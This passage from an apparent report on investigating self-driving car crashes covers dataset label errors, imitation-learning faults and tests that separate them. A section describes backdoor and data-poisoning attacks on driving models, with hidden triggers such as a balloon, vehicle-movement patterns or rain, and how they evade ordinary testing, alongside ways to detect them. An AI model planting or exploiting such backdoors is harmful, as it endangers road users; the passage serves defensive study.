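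Missing boxes can do more damage. A detector trained on many similar examples learns a confidence close to the share that labellers marked. If they miss 10% of all pedestrians at random, its confidence settles near 0.9, and a car with a threshold of 0.5 still detects everyone. But if they skip 60% of the pedestrians standing behind parked cars, its confidence for them settles near 0.4, and the car ignores them all. Real detectors also learn from other pedestrians, so their confidence rarely matches the marked share this closely.

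The total error rate can therefore mislead. If people behind parked cars make up 5% of pedestrians, leaving 60% of them unlabelled removes only 3% of the pedestrian labels. That dataset has fewer errors than the one with 10% missing at random, but a detector trained on it is more dangerous.

Automatic labellers tend to make systematic errors, because the same model usually repeats its mistake on similar scenes. *Robust Object Detection with Pseudo Labels from VLMs using Per-Object Co-teaching* (2025) trains two detectors on labels from a vision-language model. Each detector selects the labels with the smallest losses, and the other trains on them, on the theory that models learn clean patterns before noise. This should remove scattered errors, but a mistake that the labeller makes consistently is also an easy pattern to learn, so it may survive. Correct labels for unusual objects may also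 have large losses and be discarded.

### What audits of public datasets found

In *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022) audited lidar recordings that commercial vendors had labelled. Their tool compares the vendor's bounding boxes with those from a detector. If the detector follows something of plausible size and speed for several moments and no labeller has marked it, the tool flags it for a person to check. They found missing labels in 32 of 46 scenes from a public Lyft dataset.

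In one 15-second scene from the researchers' own organisation, the tool flagged 18 of the 24 unlabelled objects that a full manual search found. It also flagged a motorcycle that passed close to the car and was in view for less than a second. The vendor and the organisation's first audit had both missed it.

Later audits concentrated on KITTI, a German street dataset from 2012 that researchers still use. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people mark every object they could see, draw boxes around them, and choose a class, with at least 11 people voting on each. Experts then searched a sample of images for missed objects. The original labels omitted 41.5% of the visible objects in KITTI and 11.1% in Cityscapes, another street dataset. Even the new labels omitted 11.6% and 3.8%, respectively.

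The error rate depends heavily on which objects are counted. The table gives errors as a percentage of the original number of labels. "Large and clear" objects are at least 40 pixels tall and have a class probability of at least 80% after voting.

| Error | KITTI, all | KITTI, large and clear | Cityscapes, all | Cityscapes, large and clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing box | 57.4% | 2.4% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
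| Misplaced box | 18.1% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| Wrong class | 2.6% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Many of the missing boxes in KITTI are deliberate, because its makers left some areas unlabelled and told users to ignore them. The missing boxes can still do harm if a developer trains on the images without excluding those areas. The 40-pixel cut-off also leaves out distant people, as the cut-offs in the pedestrian studies did.

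A smaller check gave a similar result. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) corrected the labels in 97 KITTI images, removing 41 of the 566 boxes and adding 430. All but five of the additions were cars, mostly hidden, distant or cut off by the edge of the image. *AutoVDC* (2025) used a vision-language model to check KITTI and found 39 wrong labels in a test set, including vans labelled as cars. That count leaves out objects that nobody had labelled.

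*From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) estimates that between 18% and 49% of pedestrian labels are missing or misplaced, depending on the criteria. The lower figure comes from 206 errors in 1,497 images. Of these errors, 97 were pedestrians with no box and 109 were boxes in the wrong place.

Timing causes a more systematic error. A rotating lidar takes about a tenth of a second to scan its surroundings, but a dataset gives all the boxes in a scan the same time. If the laser hits a car 30 milliseconds after that time, a box drawn around the laser points is too far forward by

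$$v\,\Delta t = 30 \times 0.03 = 0.9 \text{ metres}$$

at 30 metres per second. Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, calculated where the boxes should have been in ten sequences from each of three datasets. Some boxes were up to 2.5 metres out, mostly along the direction of travel, and the errors grew with speed. In Argoverse 2 the boxes tended to be too far forward, and in MAN TruckScenes too far back. The researchers chose the ten fastest Argoverse 2 sequences, so errors in the rest of that dataset are probably smaller.

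### How wrong labels change a detector

In *Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection*, Kassem Sbeyti, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested how an automatic labeller's errors affect a detector trained on its labels. Using KITTI and BDD100K (the dataset from the skin-tone studies), they trained a "teacher" detector on a few human labels, used it to label the remaining images, and trained a "student" detector on both sets of labels.

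On KITTI, with human labels for 10% of the images, the student scored 48.5 against the teacher's 47.2. Removing the imprecision in the teacher's boxes raised the student's score to 52.2. On BDD100K, with human labels for 1% of the images, the teacher missed 64% of objects and the student scored 13.5 against the teacher's 14.4. In particular, the student did worse than the teacher on motorcycles, a rare class that the teacher had never learned well.

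A detector can also learn a dataset's labelling habits and score well because the test labels share them. In a 2026 audit, Penquitt and colleagues scored the same detectors against both the original and the corrected KITTI labels.

| Detector | Fine-tuned on KITTI | Score, original labels | Score, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | Yes | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8 | Yes | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | Yes | 65.3 | 26.7 |
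| Grounding DINO | No | 29.2 | 39.4 |
| YOLO-World | No | 19.9 | 24.4 |

The fine-tuned detectors had apparently learned to ignore the kinds of object KITTI leaves unlabelled. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector that finds objects from a text description, rose from fourth place to first. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that rankings stay largely stable, which fits their other three datasets much better than KITTI. They changed only the test labels here, so the table doesn't show how well a detector trained on the corrected labels would do.

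Justo Miro and colleagues also shifted the boxes in Argoverse 2's test labels at random, by amounts similar to the errors they had found. A leading detector's score fell from 30.5 to 26.0, a larger drop than its 2.3-point lead over the previous best detector. But the real errors are mostly in the same direction. A detector trained on boxes that are too far forward will place its own boxes too far forward, and it will score better for doing so if the test labels have the same error.

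These experiments measure detection, and how much a detection error affects driving depends on the planner. A box placed 0.9 metres too far forward hardly matters when the car is following another vehicle 50 metres ahead, but it matters much more when the planner is choosing a gap between two fast cars.

### Poisoned data and backdoors

Data poisoning means altering training data on purpose so that the trained system misbehaves. In a backdoor attack, the system misbehaves only when a chosen cue appears. The cue can be an ordinary object, such as a red balloon.

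Suppose an attacker alters 500 of a million training clips so that a car learns to keep going whenever it sees a certain balloon. That is only 0.05% of the data, but every clip with the balloon pairs it with the same wrong response. The model can learn this response for the same reason it learned to ignore pedestrians behind parked cars. If none of the 10,000 clips in the ordinary test contains the balloon, the car's score will look normal.

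*BadDreamer* (2026) attacks a video world model, which predicts what the road ahead will look like. The attacker can add a small fraction of poisoned videos to a developer's fine-tuning data, but can't change the recorded driving actions or the software in the car. When a trigger cue is present, the poisoned model predicts a clear road, and the planner then chooses a path that doesn't avoid a hazard. Auditing the action labels would find nothing, because they are all genuine. The paper measures the attack's success by the planned path, which is weaker evidence than a physical car failing to brake.

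The cue can also be the way other vehicles move. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) poisons the recordings from which end-to-end driving models learn by reinforcement learning. The models misbehave when several nearby cars follow a particular pattern. Additional training examples teach them to drive normally when the pattern is only similar, which makes accidental discovery less likely. An attacker would need several drivers to reproduce the pattern accurately in real traffic.

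Researchers at Georgia Tech found a related weakness, named VillainNet, in "super networks" that contain many smaller networks and switch between them as conditions change. A backdoor could stay inactive until the car responds to rain, for example, and would then almost certainly work. A test in dry weather might never run the affected smaller network. The university also describes hackers holding a robotaxi's passengers hostage, but this scenario is hypothetical.

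In all three cases, someone must have tampered with the data or the model before the car reached the road. This is hard for a stranger, but easier for an employee, a labelling contractor or the supplier of a ready-made model.

### Tracing an error to its training examples

The easiest check is to read the provenance records, which should show who recorded each clip, which person or model labelled it, under which instructions, and who has changed it since. If a car misses wheelchair users and one contractor labelled most of the wheelchair clips, the investigator can start with that contractor's labels. Such records are often incomplete. Saeeda and colleagues list poor logging and missing calibration data among the problems experts described, and Justo Miro and colleagues note that most driving datasets lack the timing of individual laser points, without which the error they study is very hard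 to diagnose. Even a complete record can accurately describe how a label was made without showing that the label is wrong, or show that an authorised employee changed it without showing whether the change was tampering.

The investigator can then have several people relabel the suspect clips and see where they disagree. This helps identify ambiguous objects, but people can all make the same mistake, especially if they see a suggested answer. When Penquitt and colleagues showed labellers a proposed class in 2026, the average probability of choosing it rose by 6 percentage points on Cityscapes and 17 on kitchen objects from a general dataset, but did not rise on KITTI. An automatic labeller's output can sway the people reviewing it in the same way.

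Careless relabelling can make labels less accurate. In their 2025 audit, Penquitt and colleagues asked 11 people simply whether a box contained a pedestrian, and this introduced more errors than it removed. Splitting the question in two and collecting more answers reduced the new errors but took about twice as long per box.

Software can choose which clips to relabel, but it misses many errors. The best methods in the 2025 audit missed up to 66% of them under the loosest criteria. The 2026 audit tested three specialised tools, and all did worse than listing a detector's most confident disagreements with the labels. On Cityscapes, that simpler method found only 44% of the errors, and 72% of its alarms were false. Many such tools had scored better on artificial errors. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) trains a tool on artificial errors and reports that it also beats earlier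 methods on real ones.

Relabelling works forward from the data. An investigator can also work backwards from the car's mistake by estimating which training examples pushed the model towards it. Suppose the car labelled a wheelchair user as background. Each training step on example $i$ changes the loss for that wrong answer by roughly

$$\Delta L_{\text{wrong}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{wrong}} \cdot g_i$$

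where $\eta$ is the step size, $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on example $i$, and $g_{\text{wrong}}$ is the gradient of the loss when "background" counts as the correct answer. If the result is negative, the example made the mistake more likely. Adding up these changes over saved copies of the model from different stages of training gives each example a score, and the investigator looks at the most influential ones first.

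A high score doesn't mean that a label is wrong, because a correctly labelled shopping trolley might also make the model more likely to ignore wheelchairs. The method can miss a large group of similar errors. If 1,000 near-identical clips caused the mistake, removing any one of them would change little, so each would get a low score. The method also can't identify examples that nobody collected.

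To search for a backdoor, engineers can add possible cues to ordinary scenes and check whether the driving changes. Adding balloons, stickers and signs would not reveal a cue made up of several cars' movements or a change in the weather. There are also too many combinations to test, since a thousand objects in 50 positions under 20 kinds of weather already make a million scenes. Another method is to look for groups of training examples that produce unusual activity inside the network.

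The strongest check is to apply the but-for test to training by retraining the model without the suspect data and rerunning the event. Training runs vary by chance, so engineers need several with the suspect data and several without, which is expensive for a large model. Losing data can itself change the result, so they should also do a comparison run that removes an equal amount of similar but unsuspected data instead. When Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues excluded every KITTI image in which the teacher model had missed something, the training set shrank from 5,866 images to 2,668 and the student model's score fell by a point.

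If a supplier's base model contains a backdoor, repeating only the developer's own fine-tuning with clean data may not remove it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, includes the supply chain among the security challenges for AI in self-driving cars.

### Has poisoned data caused a crash?

No investigator appears to have attributed a crash on a public road to poisoned training data. This is only modest evidence that no such crash has happened, because investigators rarely examine training data, and a backdoor that worked once would look like an ordinary missed detection. Still, accidental label errors are common enough that an investigator should usually consider them first.

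The better-known attacks on driving software target the finished system rather than its training data. For example, someone might put stickers on a stop sign to make cars misread it. *Incident 159* in the AI Incident Database reports another such attack, in which Tencent's Keen Security Lab found that specially crafted inputs could fool the lane recognition in Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Tesla questioned whether the attacks were practical on real roads.

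An investigator can run two tests to tell whether stickers on a sign fooled the car by themselves or triggered an error learned from tampered training data. The first test replays the event with the stickers removed. If the car then reads the sign correctly, it was reacting to the stickers, but this is true of both kinds of attack. The second test puts the stickers back and runs a model trained without the suspect data. If this model also misreads the sign, the suspect data were not necessary for the error. If only the original model misreads it, the suspect data probably taught it to, and the investigator has to find out whether somebody put them there on purpose.

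## Checking what imitation training taught the system

A driving model can learn the wrong thing from correctly labelled recordings of skilled drivers. Imitation training doesn't test whether the model acts for the same reasons as the drivers, or what it does in situations the drivers never faced. An investigator who finds no gaps, wrong labels or tampering in the data still has to work out what the model learned from the recordings.

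### How small errors lead to unfamiliar situations

Suppose every driver in the recordings enters a certain bend at 35 to 40 km/h. The model brakes slightly late and enters at 45. The recordings contain no examples of steering through the bend at that speed, so the car runs wide and ends up partly in the oncoming lane, where there are no examples at all. The original error was small, but each later decision starts from a situation less like the recordings than the one before.

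Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the possible cost grows with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound as

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

$J(\pi)$ is the model's expected total cost over $T$ steps, $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's, and $\varepsilon$ is the average probability that the model picks a different action from the expert. The bound assumes that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that $\varepsilon$ is measured only in situations the expert gets into, as in an ordinary test on recorded driving.

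With $T = 100$ (ten seconds at ten decisions a second) and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the extra cost is at most $100^2 \times 0.001 = 10$, out of a possible 100. The cost reaches 10 only if the model makes all its errors at the first step and never recovers. It then has a 10% chance of an error at that step, and an error costs 1 at each of the 100 steps. If the errors are spread evenly over the drive but are still permanent, the expected cost is about 4.9. If the car recovers after one bad step each time, it is about 0.1. A real car may therefore stay far below the bound. Over 1,000 steps the bound is 1,000, which is the highest cost possible, so it no longer guarantees anything.

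Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. The expert drives, and engineers train a model on the recording.
2. The model drives, and the expert supplies the action it would have taken in each situation the model got into.
3. Engineers add these examples to all the earlier ones, retrain the model, and go back to the second step.

The model now gets examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. After enough rounds, the bound for the best model becomes

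$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards, and $O(1)$ is a constant that doesn't grow with $T$. With $u = 1$ and $\varepsilon_N = 0.001$, the middle term is 0.1, a hundredth of the figure for plain imitation.

That comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage. The constant could be larger than 0.1, although further rounds shrink it. $\varepsilon_N$ is the error in situations the models got into, which are often harder, so it may well be higher than 0.001. If one wrong action can put the car over a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the advantage disappears.

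DAgger worked well in a kart-racing game on a track floating in space. Plain imitation did not improve with more laps of expert driving, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries from mistakes. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each about one lap long, the kart no longer fell off the track.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain imitation can also keep total error growing only in proportion to $T$. Their proof assumes an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, one model for all time steps, some setting of that model's parameters that would reproduce the expert exactly, and a loss that heavily penalises giving a low probability to the expert's action. Under these conditions, DAgger's extra expert advice brings no general benefit.

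In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that when a model imitates continuous actions like steering, its errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system where small disturbances die away by themselves. Such a model will hardly ever pick exactly the same steering angle as an expert, whereas a model playing chess can pick exactly the same move. If a deviation grows by 5% per step, one centimetre becomes 1.3 metres after 100 steps. The proof uses specially constructed systems and covers fairly simple models, whose output changes smoothly with the input. In their simulations, planning several actions at a time reduced the problem.

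Neither theorem predicts how fast errors grow in a particular car, so an investigator has to measure the growth. Foster and colleagues found that errors did not grow with task length in a simulated walking robot, which, like a car, has continuous actions, so exponential growth is not inevitable.

### Relying on the wrong input

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate a different fault with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. One model is trained on images that include the dashboard, and another on the same images with the dashboard hidden. Both match the recorded driving well. The first learns to brake when the light is on, which is right in almost every frame. On the road, though, the light comes on only after the car brakes, so a model that waits for the light never starts braking for a pedestrian. The second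 model can't see the light, so it has to learn to respond to the pedestrian.

The typical symptom of causal confusion is that a model drives worse when it has more information. De Haan and colleagues reproduce a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Two models had the same design, but only one received the car's past positions.

| Measure | With past positions | Without |
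|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting recorded actions (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The model with past positions predicted the expert better but drove worse on every measure. The collision figures varied a lot, with spreads of 5.72 and 2.55, so they are weak evidence by themselves. The experiment also does not show what information the model used from the past positions. De Haan and colleagues ran more controlled tests, in which they deliberately added the previous action to the input. In Pong, a model given the previous action had a lower error on unseen recordings than one without it, but scored fewer points.

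To find the right inputs, the researchers train one network with random sets of inputs hidden and tell it which ones it can see. They then let it act with different sets hidden and record how well it does. In the brake-light car, for example, a run might score 1 for stopping in time and 0 for hitting the pedestrian.

| Pedestrian visible to the model | Light visible to the model | Score |
|---|---|---|
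| Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Yes | No | 1 |
| No | Yes | 0 |
| No | No | 0 |

On average, seeing the pedestrian raises the score by 0.5 and seeing the light lowers it by 0.5. The method therefore keeps the pedestrian and drops the light. With 30 inputs there are over a billion combinations, so the method estimates each input's effect by linear regression on a sample of runs.

The version that scores runs needed only tens of them to find the right inputs in two simple control tasks. In Pong, it kept the ball and paddles and dropped the number that showed the previous action. In another version, an expert says what to do in selected situations, and no runs are scored. That worked in the two control tasks but not in the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues did not try either version on driving, where the inputs are harder to separate. When they scrambled the inputs of one control task so that each mixed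 several facts, the results got worse.

### Copying the last action and staying stopped

Two successive camera images can reveal what the driver just did, such as braking, even without a dashboard light. Drivers mostly keep doing what they were doing a moment ago, so a model can usually predict their next action by inferring the last one and repeating it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) calls a model that does this a copycat.

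Suppose a driver brakes at a red light for 30 seconds and then accelerates for 10. At ten decisions a second, the driver chooses to brake 300 times and then to accelerate 100 times. A model that always repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only once in these 400 decisions, when the light turns green, so it is 99.75% accurate. In a real car, it would repeat its own previous action, so it would keep braking and never leave the light.

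Wen and colleagues tested whether imitation-trained models were copying earlier actions by training a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. If a model copies, its actions should be easier to predict than the expert's, and they were in all six simulated robot tasks. In the humanoid robot task, the squared prediction error was 0.693 for the expert's actions and 0.018 for the model's. Some models controlling a running robot never started to move. None of the tasks involved driving, but the test needs only a record of actions, so an investigator could run it on a car's log.

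Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a related habit in a model driving in the CARLA simulator. The model received a single camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command, so it could not copy from earlier images. But a stationary car in the recordings nearly always stayed stationary, so the model learned to associate zero speed with not accelerating. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem. They counted a trip as an inertia failure if the car stood still, without trying to accelerate, for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out.

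Inertia failures became more common as training data increased from 2 to 100 hours, and the models trained on only 10 hours drove best in most conditions. All the recordings came from one small town, so the extra hours added many more ordinary red lights but little variety. Adding data can therefore make this fault worse, though this may not apply to a company that records in dozens of cities.

To fix this, they trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image, which makes it more likely to detect cues such as a clear road ahead. The table gives the percentage of trips completed without a collision.

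| Traffic | Training town, without speed prediction | Training town, with it | New town and weather, without | New town and weather, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 97 | 66 | 90 |
| Regular | 72 | 83 | 54 | 56 |
| Dense | 28 | 42 | 13 | 24 |

The change helped in every condition, though hardly at all in regular traffic in the new town, and some cars still got stuck.

Making a car set off more readily can also make it crash more. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2021) therefore counts both collisions and cases of inertia, where the car fails to set off. Its method compresses the scene into 128 variables and keeps those whose past values help to predict the car's speed. It kept two, and reduced inertia by more than 75% and collisions by more than 30% in the CARLA simulator. However, a variable can help to predict the speed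 without causing it. A brake light, for example, might well pass this test unless the other variables already showed that the car was braking.

ChauffeurNet, an earlier driving model, used a simpler remedy, which was to randomly hide the car's past motion during training. De Haan and colleagues tried this in their own tasks. It helped in only one of three Atari games. It helped in both control tasks, but less than their own method did.

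Recent end-to-end systems still have these problems. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) identifies causal confusion as the most significant reason why such systems do well on recordings but badly when they drive. It attributes the confusion to the recorded paths as well as the inputs. A human driver may drift 30 centimetres off the centre of the lane for a reason the cameras can't capture, or for no reason at all, and a model trained to reproduce the drift can learn to associate it with irrelevant details in its input.

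### When the expert can see more than the model

A model can't learn the parts of an expert's behaviour that depend on information missing from the model's inputs. Codevilla and colleagues used an expert program that knew the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian in the simulator. They programmed it to react only to visible pedestrians, which reduced the difference between the information the expert acted on and what the model could see, but the model still had to drive from one camera image.

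Suppose one parked van in ten hides a pedestrian, and the expert knows which one. It brakes at 5 metres per second squared for that van and doesn't brake for the other nine. All ten vans look the same in the model's input. If the model minimises the squared error, it will learn the average and brake at 0.5 metres per second squared for every van, which is too little when a pedestrian is there and unnecessary otherwise. If it minimises the absolute error, as Codevilla and colleagues' model did, it will learn the median and not brake at all. More recordings would not change either result. Foster and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply here, because no setting of the model's parameters can reproduce this expert.

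A car's sensors can also detect things the human driver misses. If the lidar detects a cyclist whom the driver fails to notice, the recording shows a cyclist and no braking, and the model may learn to ignore cyclists in that position. Samsami and colleagues cite earlier work showing that when expert and learner have different inputs, good imitation does not guarantee good results.

An expert with perfect information can still be useful. Huang and colleagues list results for a system called TCP-traj with and without training on the internal features of such an expert. Its average success across five driving skills was 34.22% with this training and 28.51% without.

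### What a low open-loop error can hide

The usual open-loop measure is the average distance between the planned path and the one the human drove. Suppose model A is 10 centimetres off in 99 scenes and 5 metres off in one, where it fails to brake for a child. Its average error is about 15 centimetres. Model B brakes for the child but stays half a metre behind the human's path in all 100 scenes. Its average error is 50 centimetres, more than three times model A's, so this measure ranks model A higher even though it hits the child.

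The best-known demonstration is AD-MLP, a small network from 2023 that plans from the car's own recent motion without camera images. It scored about as well as camera-based planners on nuScenes, a popular set of recordings. Repeating recent motion works well there because the car's motion changes little most of the time. The title of the 2024 study that presented BEV-Planner raises the question of whether "ego status" (the car's own speed and motion) is all you need for open-loop driving. Huang and colleagues cite the study as evidence that open-loop errors and collision rates do not fully reflect how a system will drive.

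They also list results for a range of systems on Bench2Drive. These are some of them, including their own system, PGS.

| System | Average path error, open-loop (metres) | Driving score, closed-loop | Trips completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 0.62 | 63.46 | 35.01% |
| UniAD-Base | 0.73 | 45.81 | 16.36% |
| PGS | 0.77 | 78.08 | 48.64% |
| VAD-Base | 0.91 | 42.35 | 15.00% |
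| DriveAdapter | 1.01 | 64.22 | 33.08% |
| TCP-traj | 1.70 | 59.90 | 30.00% |
| AD-MLP | 3.64 | 18.05 | 0.00% |

AD-MLP can't see the road and, as expected, did not complete a single trip. It also had by far the largest open-loop error, because Bench2Drive's recordings are full of merging, overtaking and emergency braking, where copying the recent motion fails. How well an open-loop test detects this kind of failure therefore depends partly on how eventful its recordings are.

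Huang and colleagues give the path errors and driving scores of 13 systems. The rank correlation between a low path error and a high driving score works out at only about 0.34. Three of the systems, including DriveAdapter and TCP-traj, trained on an expert's internal features, and without them the correlation is about 0.84. Path error thus seems to rank systems reasonably well when they learned in similar ways but poorly when their training methods differ, though 13 systems are too few to be sure.

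An experiment on PGS suggests the same. A version trained only by imitation had a path error of 0.87 metres and succeeded in 14.89% of merging and overtaking scenarios. Another version, trained without imitation loss to follow lane centres and avoid the predicted positions of other vehicles, had an error of 2.89 metres but succeeded in 33.40% of the scenarios. A car can drive well at a different speed from the human driver, and after two seconds it will be several metres from where the human was.

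Open-loop tests work better when they score a plan's likely consequences instead of its distance from a human's path. NAVSIM does this, and its scores agreed closely with closed-loop scores in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* Closed-loop scores can also be flawed. In Bench2Drive, for example, the controller replaced some models' steering. But only a closed-loop test lets a model's errors build up, so an investigator who suspects accumulating errors needs one.

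### Tests that separate the faults

An investigator can begin by running the model both open-loop and closed-loop in the scene where it failed. If the model's open-loop plan, which starts from the human's position and recent motion, is wrong, the model never learned to handle that scene, and the training data are a natural place to look. If that plan is good but the model fails when it drives closed-loop, the more likely explanations are accumulated errors, a misleading input or copying. Four further tests help to distinguish these explanations.

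In a simulator, the investigator places the car 10, 25, 50 and 100 centimetres to one side of its usual line, and repeats the test with small changes in angle and speed. If the car returns to its line when started 25 centimetres away but drifts further off when started at 50, its training data probably lacks examples of recovery. The investigator also records the deviation at each step, because steady growth and accelerating growth call for different degrees of urgency.

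An investigator can check whether a model relies on a suspect input by changing only that input by hand. To test the brake light, the investigator edits the dashboard and keeps the road scene the same. If the car brakes on an empty road when the light is on, and fails to brake for a pedestrian when it is off, the model is relying on the light. Testing with the light both on and off helps because hiding part of an image can disturb a network just by making the image unfamiliar.

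Retraining the model with the input hidden avoids that problem. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes such a test in Pong. A model trained with the score visible played badly whether or not the score was on the screen, but a model trained with the score hidden played well in both cases. The first model had evidently learned to use the score, which has no bearing on where to move the paddle.

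**Replacing the motion history** can show whether a car is copying its past motion. If a car has stopped at a light and does not move when it turns green, the investigator can leave the current image alone and overwrite the speed input with 5 metres per second, or replace the earlier images with ones from a moving car. If the car then sets off, it was staying still because it had been still. If it does not, it may not have recognised the green light, which is a perception fault. Wen and colleagues' predictability test is also useful here, because a copying model's actions should be easier to predict than a human's.

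An investigator can check whether the expert reacted to things the model could not detect. If the expert was a program with perfect information, the investigator can compare its reactions with what the car's sensors could detect at the time. If the model fails mainly where the expert reacted to something hidden from the sensors, its task is impossible with the information it has. If the expert was a human, video may show a cue that was outside the view of the model's cameras, such as a passenger opening a door.

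| Result | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Car recovers from small shifts but not from larger ones | Accumulated errors, with too few recoveries in the data |
| Driving follows an edited input while the road stays the same | Causal confusion |
| Car sets off only after its speed or history is replaced | Inertia or copying |
| Failures cluster where the expert reacted to something hidden | Different information for expert and model |
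| Recorded drivers did the same thing | Accurate imitation of a bad habit |

The last row is easy to overlook. If a car rolls through stop signs and the drivers in its recordings did too, the training worked as intended, and the engineers need to choose better examples.

A model can also have several of these faults, and its behaviour depends partly on chance. Codevilla and colleagues trained two copies of their model that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples. One crashed into other cars more often, and the other tended to stop for no reason. If an investigator retrains a model once without its motion history and it no longer gets stuck, the improvement may be due to a different seed rather than the missing history.

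### Comparing the remedies

The best remedy depends on which fault the tests found.

| Remedy | Fault it addresses | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger | Accumulated errors, and some causal confusion | Expert has to advise on the model's own mistakes |
| Recording deliberate disturbances | Accumulated errors | Dangerous on real roads |
| Hiding motion history | Copying | Model loses evidence of how fast others are moving |
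| Predicting speed from the image | Inertia | Only a partial cure |
| Hiding random objects | Causal confusion | Longer training, and most of the evidence is from games |
| Recording where drivers look | Causal confusion | Eye-tracking equipment, and no help with copying |
| Adding reinforcement learning | All of these, in principle | Realistic simulator and a sound reward |

DAgger is practical when the expert is a program in a simulator. With human experts it is slow, and it is unsafe to let a half-trained car drive into oncoming traffic to learn what a good driver would do next. De Haan and colleagues found that DAgger needed hundreds of expert answers in the simpler of their two control tasks and tens of thousands in the other. Waymo's practice of flagging poor driving and generating better alternatives has a similar aim, but uses a model instead of a human expert.

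Engineers can also add noise to the expert's controls, as Codevilla and colleagues did, so that the recordings include corrections. Simchowitz and colleagues gave this approach theoretical support by proving that plain imitation avoids the worst growth in errors when the expert's data are sufficiently spread out. Adding noise does not help a model that relies on the wrong input.

Removing the motion history stops the model from copying its previous action, but the model then can't tell a parked car from a moving one in a single camera image. Wen and colleagues propose a more selective method. A second network is trained to predict the previous action from the driving model's internal features, and the driving model is trained to make that prediction harder while keeping any information the previous action shares with the correct next one.

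Hiding random objects during training prevents a model from depending too much on any one of them. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* reports that this raised the average score across 27 Atari games, with the previous action shown on the screen, from 73.2% to 105.6% of a human's. The median rose much less, from 44.1% to 51.2%, so a few games account for much of the gain. Training took six hours instead of three.

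Eye-tracking gives the model a hint about what mattered to the driver. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded people's gaze during 71 minutes of simulated driving and trained a model to concentrate on the same parts of the image. Its driving score rose by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones. They trained only one model per method, so some of this gain could be due to the random seed. They also acknowledge that the method isn't designed to prevent copying. Recording that a driver looked at a red light, for example, doesn't reveal that the model is attending to its own speed.

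Huang and colleagues' lane-centre training produced a much larger improvement. Their full system succeeded in 54.17% of merging and overtaking scenarios, compared with 14.89% for the version trained only by imitation. They credit better causal reasoning, but the full system also received more explicit lane information, which could explain part of the gain. The training also depends on accurate perception, so the system would learn the wrong behaviour from a misplaced lane line.

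Reinforcement learning goes furthest, because the model learns from the results of its own actions. A car that brakes only when its brake light is already on will hit simulated pedestrians and lose reward, and a car that stays stopped at a green light will earn no reward for progress. Reinforcement learning can also help when the expert knew more than the model. A model that can't tell which vans hide a pedestrian can still learn that slowing down for all of them leads to fewer crashes. It could not have learned this by copying an expert who knew where the pedestrians were. Huang and colleagues cite RAD, a 2025 method that applies reinforcement learning in detailed reconstructions of real scenes.

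Reinforcement learning has considerable drawbacks. Codevilla and colleagues note that it typically takes millions of trial runs, and the model can exploit flaws in the reward or simulator. Starting from an imitation-trained model reduces the number of runs, but the model may keep its bad habits. For example, if the simulated traffic lights are always green by the time the car arrives, it will never have to unlearn its habit of staying stopped.

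After applying any of these remedies, engineers should therefore train several copies of the model with different random seeds and repeat the test that exposed the fault on each copy. Codevilla and colleagues trained their model 12 times and found that success in dense traffic could change by up to 42% with the seed alone. Training 12 copies of a company's full model would be very expensive, but three or four would at least let engineers check whether the improvement is larger than the differences between copies.

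## Finding why human supervision did not prevent the crash

A car that keeps making the same mistake can go a long time without hitting anyone if a person corrects it every time. When it does crash, the investigator also has to find out who was supposed to catch the error, whether they had enough time and information to do so, and why they failed. With driver assistance, that person is the driver. In a test car it is the operator, and in the Tempe crash she was looking at her phone. Driverless cars sometimes rely on remote agents, and in Austin one of them gave the wrong answer about a school bus.

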